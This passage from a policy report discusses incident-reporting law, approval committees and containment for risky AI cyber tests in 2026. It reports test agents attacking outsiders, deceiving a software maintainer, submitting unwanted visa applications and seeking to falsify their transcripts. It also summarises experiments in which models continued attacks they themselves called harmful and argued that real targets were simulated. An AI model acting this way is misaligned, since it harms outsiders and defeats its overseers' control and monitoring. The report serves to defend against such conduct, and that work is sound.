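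Both accounts list cyberattacks as an example of a serious breach, so the developer probably has five days to report the clinic incident. The developer could dispute that the incident was serious, probably with success if the agent only scanned the clinic's website, but not if it used a live password to copy patient records. A developer that hasn't yet put the model on the EU market can argue more strongly that the duty doesn't apply. That would leave a gap, since unreleased models caused several of the 2026 incidents. The nonprofit has no duty under Article 55 because it did not make the model.

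This duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Article 101 caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act has a separate reporting rule, Article 73, for "high-risk" systems such as AI that sorts job applicants. The provider must notify the authorities of the country where the incident happened, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The usual deadline is 15 days, or ten if someone may have died. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised by Latham & Watkins, companies in sectors that already have equivalent rules would mostly report under those instead. A hacking agent in a research sandbox is unlikely to be a high-risk system. In any case, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027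 at the earliest, so nobody has to report the clinic incident under Article 73.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above a revenue threshold.

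The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, is narrow. It covers the following events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
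- a loss of control of the model causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception

Nobody has to report the clinic break-in to California, because it fits none of these. The agent took records, not model weights, and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the agent also fooled the nonprofit's monitor, that probably wouldn't count either, because the statute refers to the developer's controls, not a tester's.

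OpenAI's incident is a harder case. OpenAI was both developer and tester, and its agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts during a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give the state timely warning shouldn't depend so heavily on whether that argument succeeds.

The answer for the clinic would change if a patient got hurt. If the agent deleted an urgent appointment and the patient ended up in hospital, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control that caused an injury, even though the nonprofit was running the agent, because the statute does not specify who must have lost control.

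The nonprofit or the clinic could send California a report voluntarily, because the law lets the public file reports. Anyone who files a report must explain why the incident qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

**New York.** The RAISE Act uses the same list of events, so it wouldn't cover the clinic either. The governor first signed it in December 2025, and a final amendment followed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It isn't in force yet, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

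From then on, developers will have 72 hours to report, much less than in California. The 72 hours will start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a long investigation to end. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill published by the New York State Senate gives victims no right to sue under the Act, and developers can still argue that somebody else was responsible, such as the nonprofit in the clinic case.

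The White House made the newest demand on 9 October 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model submitted one application in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

The next day the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose and fix such incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions*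 (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the developers.

It is unclear how binding this is. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", yet they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. One of them, Emil Michael, had yet to build the system companies would use to report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The dated commitments that six companies made under the White House Accord in December don't include incident reporting (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

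The developer in the clinic case should report anyway, because it will need Washington's goodwill and the demand apparently covers an incident as minor as a few unwanted visa forms. It is unclear whether a nonprofit tester counts as an AI company for this purpose.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Who must report the clinic break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Yes | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cyber breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably the developer |
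| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk duties postponed | 2 to 15 days | No fine in this case, since the rule doesn't apply | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million per violation | Nobody, unless someone is hurt |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody, even after it starts, unless someone is hurt |
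| White House demand of October 2026 | Announced, but of doubtful legal force | "Immediately", with no set number of days | None stated | The developer; unclear for the tester |

### The developer has the duty, but the tester may have the facts

The nonprofit will often be the first to know about a break-in, because it runs the agent and reads the logs. It might reasonably assume that reporting is the developer's job and say nothing. The developer may then not know that there is anything to report, and its reporting deadline may never start. A contract can fix this by requiring the nonprofit to call the developer within an hour or so.

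Shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped most of the victims in 2026, because the longest waits came before anyone had discovered the incidents. A 72-hour limit that starts when the developer learns of an incident doesn't shorten those waits. To do that, a law would have to require someone to look for incidents, for instance by reviewing the network logs within a day of each test.

A report to a government does not reach the clinic either. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state, not the people affected, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the legislators who receive them may see versions with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymised totals, and the first summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York's reports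 will also be confidential.

The clinic may have the clearest duty to report. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data must generally tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The tester's phone call could therefore start the clinic's deadline. The clinic will need the tester's logs for its report, which is one more reason for the tester to send them quickly.

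### Does anyone have to announce a risky test?

None of these rules requires developers to notify or consult a government before an outside test. Some do require them to tell a government or the public about testing in general. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their use of outside testers. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far such testers were involved, but by then the tests are usually over. Large developers must also send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries don't have to list planned tests.

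Under California's law, lending a model to a tester doesn't trigger the disclosures required for a release, because the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it. New York's law has the same exclusion. This is sensible, because developers would arrange fewer outside tests if they had to publish a full report before each one. But it also means that a nonprofit can receive an unreleased model with its filters off and connect it to the internet without any public body hearing about it.

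Article 55 of the EU's AI rules also gives developers a reason to commission more risky tests, because it requires them to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. It doesn't require them to announce each test. As far as outsiders can tell, the US framework is no different, but this is harder to check because its final text is secret.

There is a reasonable case for requiring a short notice to a national cyber security agency before a cyber test. When Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement, it did not know whose agents were responsible. An agency with a list of the cyber tests running that week could have called each tester to ask whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI might then have checked its logs several days earlier.

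Such a rule would have to cover tests that are supposed to be offline, because OpenAI and Anthropic both thought theirs were. It couldn't require a separate notice for each run, because a single developer can carry out more than a hundred thousand runs, and no agency could make use of that many notices. An agency could manage one notice for each series of tests, with the dates, the network addresses and a phone number that someone answers at night. It would also have to guard the notices, since a thief could use them to find powerful models with their filters off.

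Notice to a government would still do little for outsiders unless they could reach someone who had read the notice. AISI is itself a government body, but that did not help the software maintainer its agent deceived in July. An agency that collects these notices should therefore also run a phone line that anyone can call to ask whether a strange account they have encountered belongs to a test, and it should be able to get the test stopped during the call.

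## Who should approve and watch a risky test?

A phone line can get a test stopped only if someone at the tester has the authority to stop it and knows how. No law makes testers ask a government first, so the people who want the results mostly decide whether to run a test and when to end it. This went wrong in two ways in the summer of 2026. AISI relied on a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models, and OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the run continue.

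### What an approver should ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the most direct official advice, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It covers tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. ASD wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise these tests, such as chief information security officers.

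There's good reason to have someone senior approve the clinic test. A researcher who has spent three months building it will find it hard to cancel the night before. A security chief can refuse it, and will be held responsible if the agent breaks into a real clinic.

ASD recommends threat modelling, which means working out beforehand how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection. In the clinic test, the code-sharing site lets people post as well as download, so the agent could open an account and write to strangers. The password to the invented clinic's database might also open a real system if an employee has reused it. ASD advises using short-lived passwords that the tester can cancel quickly, which limits the damage because a stolen password then works for hours instead of months.

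The approver also needs evidence that the precautions exist, since Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly believed their machines were offline. Someone outside the team can try to reach a public website from a test machine and record what happens.

There is less international guidance. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, the same month as AISI's incident. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers, but it covers tests that a computer can mark and excludes tests of agents and of safeguards. It recommends turning off internet access where a test doesn't need it, but mainly to stop models from looking up the answers. It also recommends that testers record whether safeguards are on or off and justify the choice by the purpose of the test, which is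 different from justifying it to someone the test might harm.

The document's preregistration step would carry over well to riskier tests. NAAIMES defines preregistration as writing down, reviewing and approving the planned experiments before the tester starts setting up the model. This step is meant to improve the science, but an approver could also check the sandbox at the same stage. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members say their next documents will pay particular attention to agents, so rules on approval may follow.

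### Can instructions replace containment?

Telling a model to leave outsiders alone takes much less work than building and checking a sandbox. AISI had not given its agents that instruction in July, so adding one sentence to the prompt might have spared the maintainer a lot of trouble. AISI has since run experiments that help show whether it would have.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from just before it submitted malicious code to the real project. An agent on a long task eventually fills its working memory, so the software has it write a summary of its progress and continue from that. The researchers took the last summary before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part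 in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then had up to 50 turns to continue. Another AI system simulated the websites' replies, so nothing the model did reached anyone.

The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. The additions did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, although the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

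Mythos 5 gave much better answers when the researchers asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in this comparison also attacked in situations where they said it would cause harm. The results depended on the exact question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and behaviour in three models. Even so, an approver shouldn't treat a model's sensible interview answers as evidence of how it will behave ten hours into a difficult task.

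A direct order worked far better than the facts had. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials. This supports Anthropic's advice to its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions. With only 25 trials, the true failure rate in this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The rate in an ordinary test could be much lower, because every trial began with the model about to attack. A tester would also normally put the order in the original prompt, where it might have more effect than in the summary.

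Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this person could not be a stranger. A model that reasons this way could also get around the instruction "do not attack real people" by concluding that its target isn't real. A rule that lists the permitted systems is harder to evade in this way than a rule that depends on who counts as real.

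Even naming the permitted target doesn't stop every model from trying to attack others. The same researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which named a target the model was allowed to attack and began with a record of failed attempts. They counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
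|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
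| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might have gone further in an easier environment. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or scope, which seems more reassuring. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

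AISI has an interest in these results because it ran the original test, and a badly behaved model makes AISI's own mistakes look smaller. But AISI doesn't use the results to play down those mistakes. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Before approving the clinic test, the security chief should ask what the agent could do to an outsider if it ignored all its instructions. If it could break into a real clinic, a better prompt is not enough. The instructions are still worth writing, because sandboxes fail too, as OpenAI's did twice.

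### When an approval should lapse

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI already used finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in these tests, where agents were trying to break into systems. This risky exception had been easier to defend when agents were less capable of doing so.

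The table above shows how quickly a judgement like that can go out of date. The rate of attempts on outsiders rose with each newer OpenAI model, and it rose steeply between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It fell again in later Claude models, but a tester can't know in advance whether the next model's rate will be higher or lower.

An approval should therefore name the model version and lapse when a new one arrives. A new tool or network connection should also reopen the decision, since the old threat model won't cover it, and a serious incident in someone else's similar test should do the same. AISI's agents began targeting outsiders four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. A rule like this would have required AISI to reconsider its open internet access during those four days and give a reason if it carried on.

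After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them. On 1 October it reported that it had made all three. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute could now resume most of its evaluation work, though it calls the changes a first phase.

AISI tightened control of internet access, which is meant to let agents fetch what they need without letting them reach people. It also added monitoring of tests as they run, so that staff don't have to rely on a general security alarm, and reassessed the design of its tests. It had said in August that it would check that agents could solve each task by the intended route, and would assume in its planning that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

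The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI says it has also tried to improve how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations, which may matter as much as the technical changes.

The pause lasted about two months. AISI still published a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in September, using simulated environments, so a tester can stop its riskiest tests without stopping all its work. Simulating the internet can make a test safe, but the model's behaviour may then be poor evidence of what it would do on the real internet. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main replay results for a similar reason.

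### Who can stop the run?

ASD wants testers to practise their emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate systems or end a test. A rehearsal finds small problems that would matter a great deal in an emergency. The person on call may not have permission to switch off the machines, or the stop command may end the agent but not a program it started earlier. In the clinic test, a colleague could ring the emergency number one night, pretend to be calling from the code-sharing site, and time how long it takes for all the traffic to stop.

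Fully stopping a test can involve more than ending the run. On 28 July, AISI also isolated the affected machines and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It later began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

People can't watch every run as it happens. A tester that begins 3,000 runs over 72 hours starts one about every 86 seconds, and some will last for hours. Software has to do most of the watching, and it should be able to end a run on its own, because an agent can do a lot of damage in the ten minutes it takes to wake somebody up. Some stops will be false alarms, and the tester will lose data. That loss is acceptable for a test with a route to the internet, because the stops protect people who get nothing out of the test.

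The person on call then has to find out what happened and whom to warn. It helps if this person did not design the test, because the designer will be quicker to assume that odd behaviour is part of the test.

Anyone watching a test should be able to stop it without asking permission, but restarting it should require the approver's agreement. If staff have to justify a stop to an annoyed manager, they will hesitate, as people on call tend to do when an alert might be a false alarm. American rules for research on people make a similar distinction. Researchers normally need their ethics board's approval before they change a study, but they can act at once to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

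The decision to restart a paused test deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July, someone with no stake in the schedule could have asked why the team thought there was only one flaw.

### Self-approval or a committee?

A senior leader at the tester isn't independent of it. Universities have long used committees to address this problem. In the United States, an ethics board for research on people must have at least five members, including someone with no other tie to the institution and someone who isn't a scientist. The board can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

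Biosafety is a closer parallel, because the main fear is that something will escape from the laboratory and hurt people who never agreed to the risk. American institutions that take federal health research money for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee. At least two of its members must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members can't take part in approving their own projects.

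Under long-standing federal guidelines, some experiments need approval from these committees before they start. For some lower-risk work, the scientist only has to notify the committee when the work begins, and much routine work is exempt. AI testers could copy this tiered system fairly easily.

| Kind of test | Who approves it | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting questions to a model that has no tools | The team | Nobody needs to watch live |
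| An agent in a sealed sandbox | A senior leader, once someone outside the team has checked the seal; the committee gets notice | Software that can end a run, and a person on call |
| An agent with reduced safeguards and any route to the internet | The committee, before the first run | The same software, and a person who is awake and watching for its alerts |
| A test that involves real people or live systems on purpose | The committee, as well as the people or owners concerned | The same, and a contact chosen by those people or owners |

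The clinic test falls in the third row because its agent can visit the code-sharing site. If the tester copied the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand and closed the connection, the test would move up a row and need less review. This gives the tester a reason to check whether the test needs internet access.

A committee might not have prevented the incidents of 2026. It would have read in Irregular's plans that the machines were offline, and a committee that only reads documents will repeat any mistakes in them. It would probably have approved the open internet access in AISI's plans a year earlier, because that was common practice and nothing terrible had happened.

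Still, a committee could have helped in other ways. The check of the seal, if done properly, would have exposed Irregular's mistake. A fixed expiry date would have forced AISI to defend its old judgement for each new model. And an open-source maintainer on the committee might well have asked what would happen if the agent started sending code to people like them. Experts on models, who are used to thinking about what a model can do, may be slower to think about who has to clean up afterwards.

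The strongest argument against committees is that they take time. Ethics and biosafety committees often meet once a month, and a full review can take several months. Testers sometimes have less than a week with a model before its release. If the committee meets after the release, testers can't find the model's flaws in time to protect its users, so a missed test can harm outsiders, as a reckless one can.

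Most of the review can happen before the model arrives. A committee doesn't need the model to approve the sandbox, the network rules, the monitor and the shutdown procedure, so it can approve them weeks ahead, much as NAAIMES suggests for the experiments themselves. When the model arrives, two members can look at the developer's early results and the attempt to escape from the sandbox, and decide within a day whether the approval still holds. They should be able to say no, even though everyone will be in a hurry by then.

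Finding qualified reviewers is harder than finding time for the review. A good reviewer understands both network security and how agents misbehave, and most people who do already work for a developer or a tester. The same outside investigator, a fairly small nonprofit called METR, investigated OpenAI's agents, agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, and is due to review AISI's. If METR's staff also sat on the committees that approved tests, they could end up investigating their own decisions.

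Testers could share a panel, as some hospitals share an ethics board, and pay its members for being on call. Some members could come from other fields. An engineer who runs a bank's penetration tests, for example, can judge whether a network is sealed without knowing much about language models. The outside members can be people whose systems an agent might reach, such as the person who looks after a clinic's computers. They need no special training to ask who will call them if something goes wrong.

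Secrecy makes it harder, but not impossible, to recruit committee members. For their inquiries into the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and that a larger group would see redacted ones. A committee could restrict access in a similar way, and it would need less information. Its members have to know about the sandbox and how well the model hacks to decide whether an agent can escape, but they don't have to know how the developer built the model.

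A shared panel would also make it harder for testers to shop around for approval. In 2009, investigators working for the US Congress made up a surgical gel and sent a plan for testing it on people to three commercial ethics boards. Two rejected the plan, and the third approved it. A tester whose plan is rejected by one committee should have to show the rejection to the next.

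## Do small developers and small testers have different duties?

An approval panel with members on call would be a heavy burden for two researchers with a rented server. California and New York already place lighter duties on small developers than on large ones, and their AI laws barely apply to testers of any size. Whether a small tester should also have lighter duties depends on in what sense it is small.

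### Small in what way?

A developer's funding, a model's capability and the size of a tester's staff often don't match. A start-up with ten employees can spend its investors' money on training a very capable model, while a giant company can train a weak one to complete sentences on a phone. Two people with a credit card can rent a model that cost somebody else a fortune to build.

The risk to an outsider depends on what the model can do, what it can reach and which safeguards are on. In the clinic test, the real clinic loses the same 340 patient records whether the tester is small or large.

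### Where the law draws the line

California's SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. The statute's text, as archived by AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. Performing 10^26 operations would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 290 days if each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

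Frontier developers below the revenue line must still report critical safety incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a short report that includes its intended uses and a way for a person to contact the company. The safety framework and the disclosures about outside testers are required only of large developers. The contact requirement could be the most useful of these rules for a clinic that has just had a break-in, provided that someone reads the messages, including at weekends.

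New York's RAISE Act will use the same two thresholds from January 2027, but its original version used different ones. Under that version, which JD Supra describes, a developer was large once it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The original also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained with the help of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

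The spending test was probably the better guide to danger. A start-up that has spent $300 million on training but sold nothing yet would have counted as large under New York's old test, but will count as small under the new one. The final law also doesn't cover a distilled model that nearly matches a frontier model, unless the distilled model's own training passes 10^26 operations.

Most testers fall outside both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A tester that fine-tunes a downloaded model probably isn't one either, because both laws' definitions depend on how much computing power the tester has used, and fine-tuning usually takes very little. The final text from the New York State Senate (2026) also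 exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. This exemption protects research, but it depends on who runs the test, regardless of what the test could do.

California's legislators knew their thresholds were a compromise. In their findings, they mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also warn that such companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may need more legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions.

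The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice concerns only the small number of companies with models in that class. The chapter therefore doesn't apply to a start-up with a weak model, but the Code's easier terms matter to a small company with a powerful one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets smaller signatories ask the Commission's AI Office for support, and the Act says that reporting commitments should reflect a company's size.

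The Code also exempts some developers from having independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. Companies of any size can use either exemption, but a small one will more often find that no qualified evaluator will take the job. A company with a powerful model but little money could then get less outside scrutiny than a rich one. It would be better to pay for its evaluator from a common fund than to exempt it.

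### Reasons to go easy on small teams

Many precautions, such as setting up a monitor, rehearsing a shutdown and briefing an outside reviewer, take nearly as much work for 20 runs as for 3,000. A large developer can spread that work over many tests. The trade group ACT (2024) made a similar complaint about paperwork while experts were drafting the EU's Code. It asked for ready-made templates and requirements tailored to small companies.

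Small testers also run fewer tests. The upper limit of Irregular's estimate is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. If every run carried that risk, a contractor with 3,000 runs would have about a 26% chance of at least one accident, and a nonprofit with 20 runs would have a 0.2% chance.

Small groups can also be more independent. METR and Apollo need a developer's goodwill to examine an unreleased model, but a group that downloads a model can test it without that goodwill and publish what it likes. If the rules are too demanding for such groups, the remaining testers will mostly be ones that developers chose. Defenders also benefit when powerful models are easy to get. During the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

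All of this justifies short forms and cheap help for small teams, but it doesn't justify letting them skip the firewall. Irregular's figure comes from one firm's simulations and is weak evidence about agents with unrestricted internet access. AISI's agents had open access in July, and about one run in twelve went out of scope. At that rate, a nonprofit that does 20 runs should expect one or two to go out of scope.

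### Small teams no longer have to use weak models

California's other reason for leniency was that smaller companies were behind the frontier. That is less reassuring now that anyone can download a strong open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run and change it on their own machines. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by a few months, though the exact gap depends on what is measured.

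*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index on 3 December. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap looks wider for hacking. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

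AISI measures these gaps mainly so that defenders know how long they have to prepare. A tester can't use them to judge whether a test is safe. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble in AISI's July test. Since November, anyone has been able to download a model with similar hacking skill, without the special access that AISI had. K3.1 Pro may not deceive a software maintainer as Mythos 5 did, but a tester who doesn't know how it will behave has more reason to contain it.

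Strong models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Some teams may not need to rent computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year.

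Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch, in a controlled test, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six versions of the browser at roughly $1,000 each, which a modest budget can cover. Firefox has more than 200 million users. If someone stole attacks like these before the fixes arrived, the danger to those users would be the same whether the thief took them from a large company or a student.

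Open-weight models still struggle with the hardest work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, solved none of a set of especially difficult challenges. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished AISI's hardest range. But breaking into a small clinic that uses an old password doesn't require that much skill.

*Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian guidance from November, already bases its standard on hazard rather than the size of the organization. It lists small and medium businesses among its intended readers and sets no lower standard for them.

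### What can notice mean when the weights are public?

A closed model's developer, if notified of a test, can watch it, suggest changes or prepare to cut off the agent. A developer that has made its model's weights public can no longer do most of these things. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI tried again until it complied.

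The tester therefore has to do the developer's share of the work. Unless it has added its own filters, it should treat the test as one with reduced safeguards, even if it hasn't switched any off. It also needs to send its notice to different people.

The most useful party to notify is usually whoever runs the computers. Many teams rent machines or pay a hosting company to run the model, and that company can shut the test down. The tester should give it the test dates, the account name and a phone number. If the tester owns the machines, it should give a trusted person outside the team the means to switch them off.

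The agent's traffic can also carry a notice. Search engines' crawlers have long sent each website a short label with their name and a contact address, and an agent's browser can do the same. The tester can also give the machine's internet address a descriptive name that leads to a page about the project. A clinic that finds strange visits in its logs then knows whom to contact. This takes almost no effort, but it helps only people who look at their logs, and it doesn't give the agent permission to do anything.

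The developer should still get the results, because it can use them to improve its next version. It can't repair the copies people already have, so delaying publication for 90 days does less good than it would with a closed model. Hosting companies should get the results too, because they can add filters to the copies they run.

Consultation is most useful before a developer releases a model's weights. American and British government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The testers found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models completed 28.5 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. In October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own service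 and promised the weights within 12 days. During that time, outsiders could test the model while the company could still withhold the weights.

Twelve days is very little time for outside tests to inform a decision to publish a model's weights, which nobody can reverse. Even a small developer that plans to publish its weights should give testers longer than a developer that can switch its model off later. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework for early testing reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

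### Three tests, the same questions

No law or published code combines size and hazard in the way the next three examples do, so their answers are analysis rather than a summary of existing rules. In each test, who should approve it and who needs to hear about it depend on what the agent could do if it ignored its instructions, whom it could reach, and who could stop it.

**A start-up tests its own weak model offline.** Six people have trained a small model to sort clinic appointments. They want to know whether it would reveal one patient's details to another, so they fill a laptop with invented patients and turn off its network connection. The model can't plan an attack, and the laptop can't reach any outside system. Somebody should try to open a website from the laptop and record that it failed. After that, the founder can approve the test informally, and nobody outside the company needs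 to know about it.

The start-up does have to check that its model is weak. If it had built its product by fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would be strong even though its task was modest. The offline test would still be safe, but the start-up would need to reconsider the risks before connecting the model to anything.

A two-person nonprofit wants to know how many clinics use outdated booking software, and whether an AI agent can find out. It plans to run K3.1 Pro, an open-weight agent, on the live internet for a week. Reading the clinics' public pages would answer the question, but the agent might also try a few passwords to make sure, or write to a receptionist. AI Village's agents sent hundreds of unwanted emails with no hostile purpose.

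Of the three tests, this one poses the most risk to outsiders as planned, and two people can watch it for far fewer than the 168 hours in a week. The pair don't need anyone's permission to start it, because the developer has already given the model away and neither American law covers the nonprofit.

The pair should run a smaller test. They could run the agent for six hours a day while one of them watches. A firewall could limit the agent to the public pages of listed clinics and block logins, forms and email. A spending limit at the hosting company would end the run if both of them missed an alarm. Somebody outside the team should also approve the plan, perhaps through a shared panel or a university's research office. If they can't arrange all this, they can download the pages first and let the agent work on the copies.

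**A contractor tests a large developer's pre-release model.** The contractor has 15 staff and three days to finish 3,000 runs. The filters are off, and both companies believe the sandbox is offline. The model may be more capable than anything the public can use. If the sandbox works, outsiders are safer than they would be with the nonprofit's unconfined agent. If it fails, the same mistake could recur across thousands of runs.

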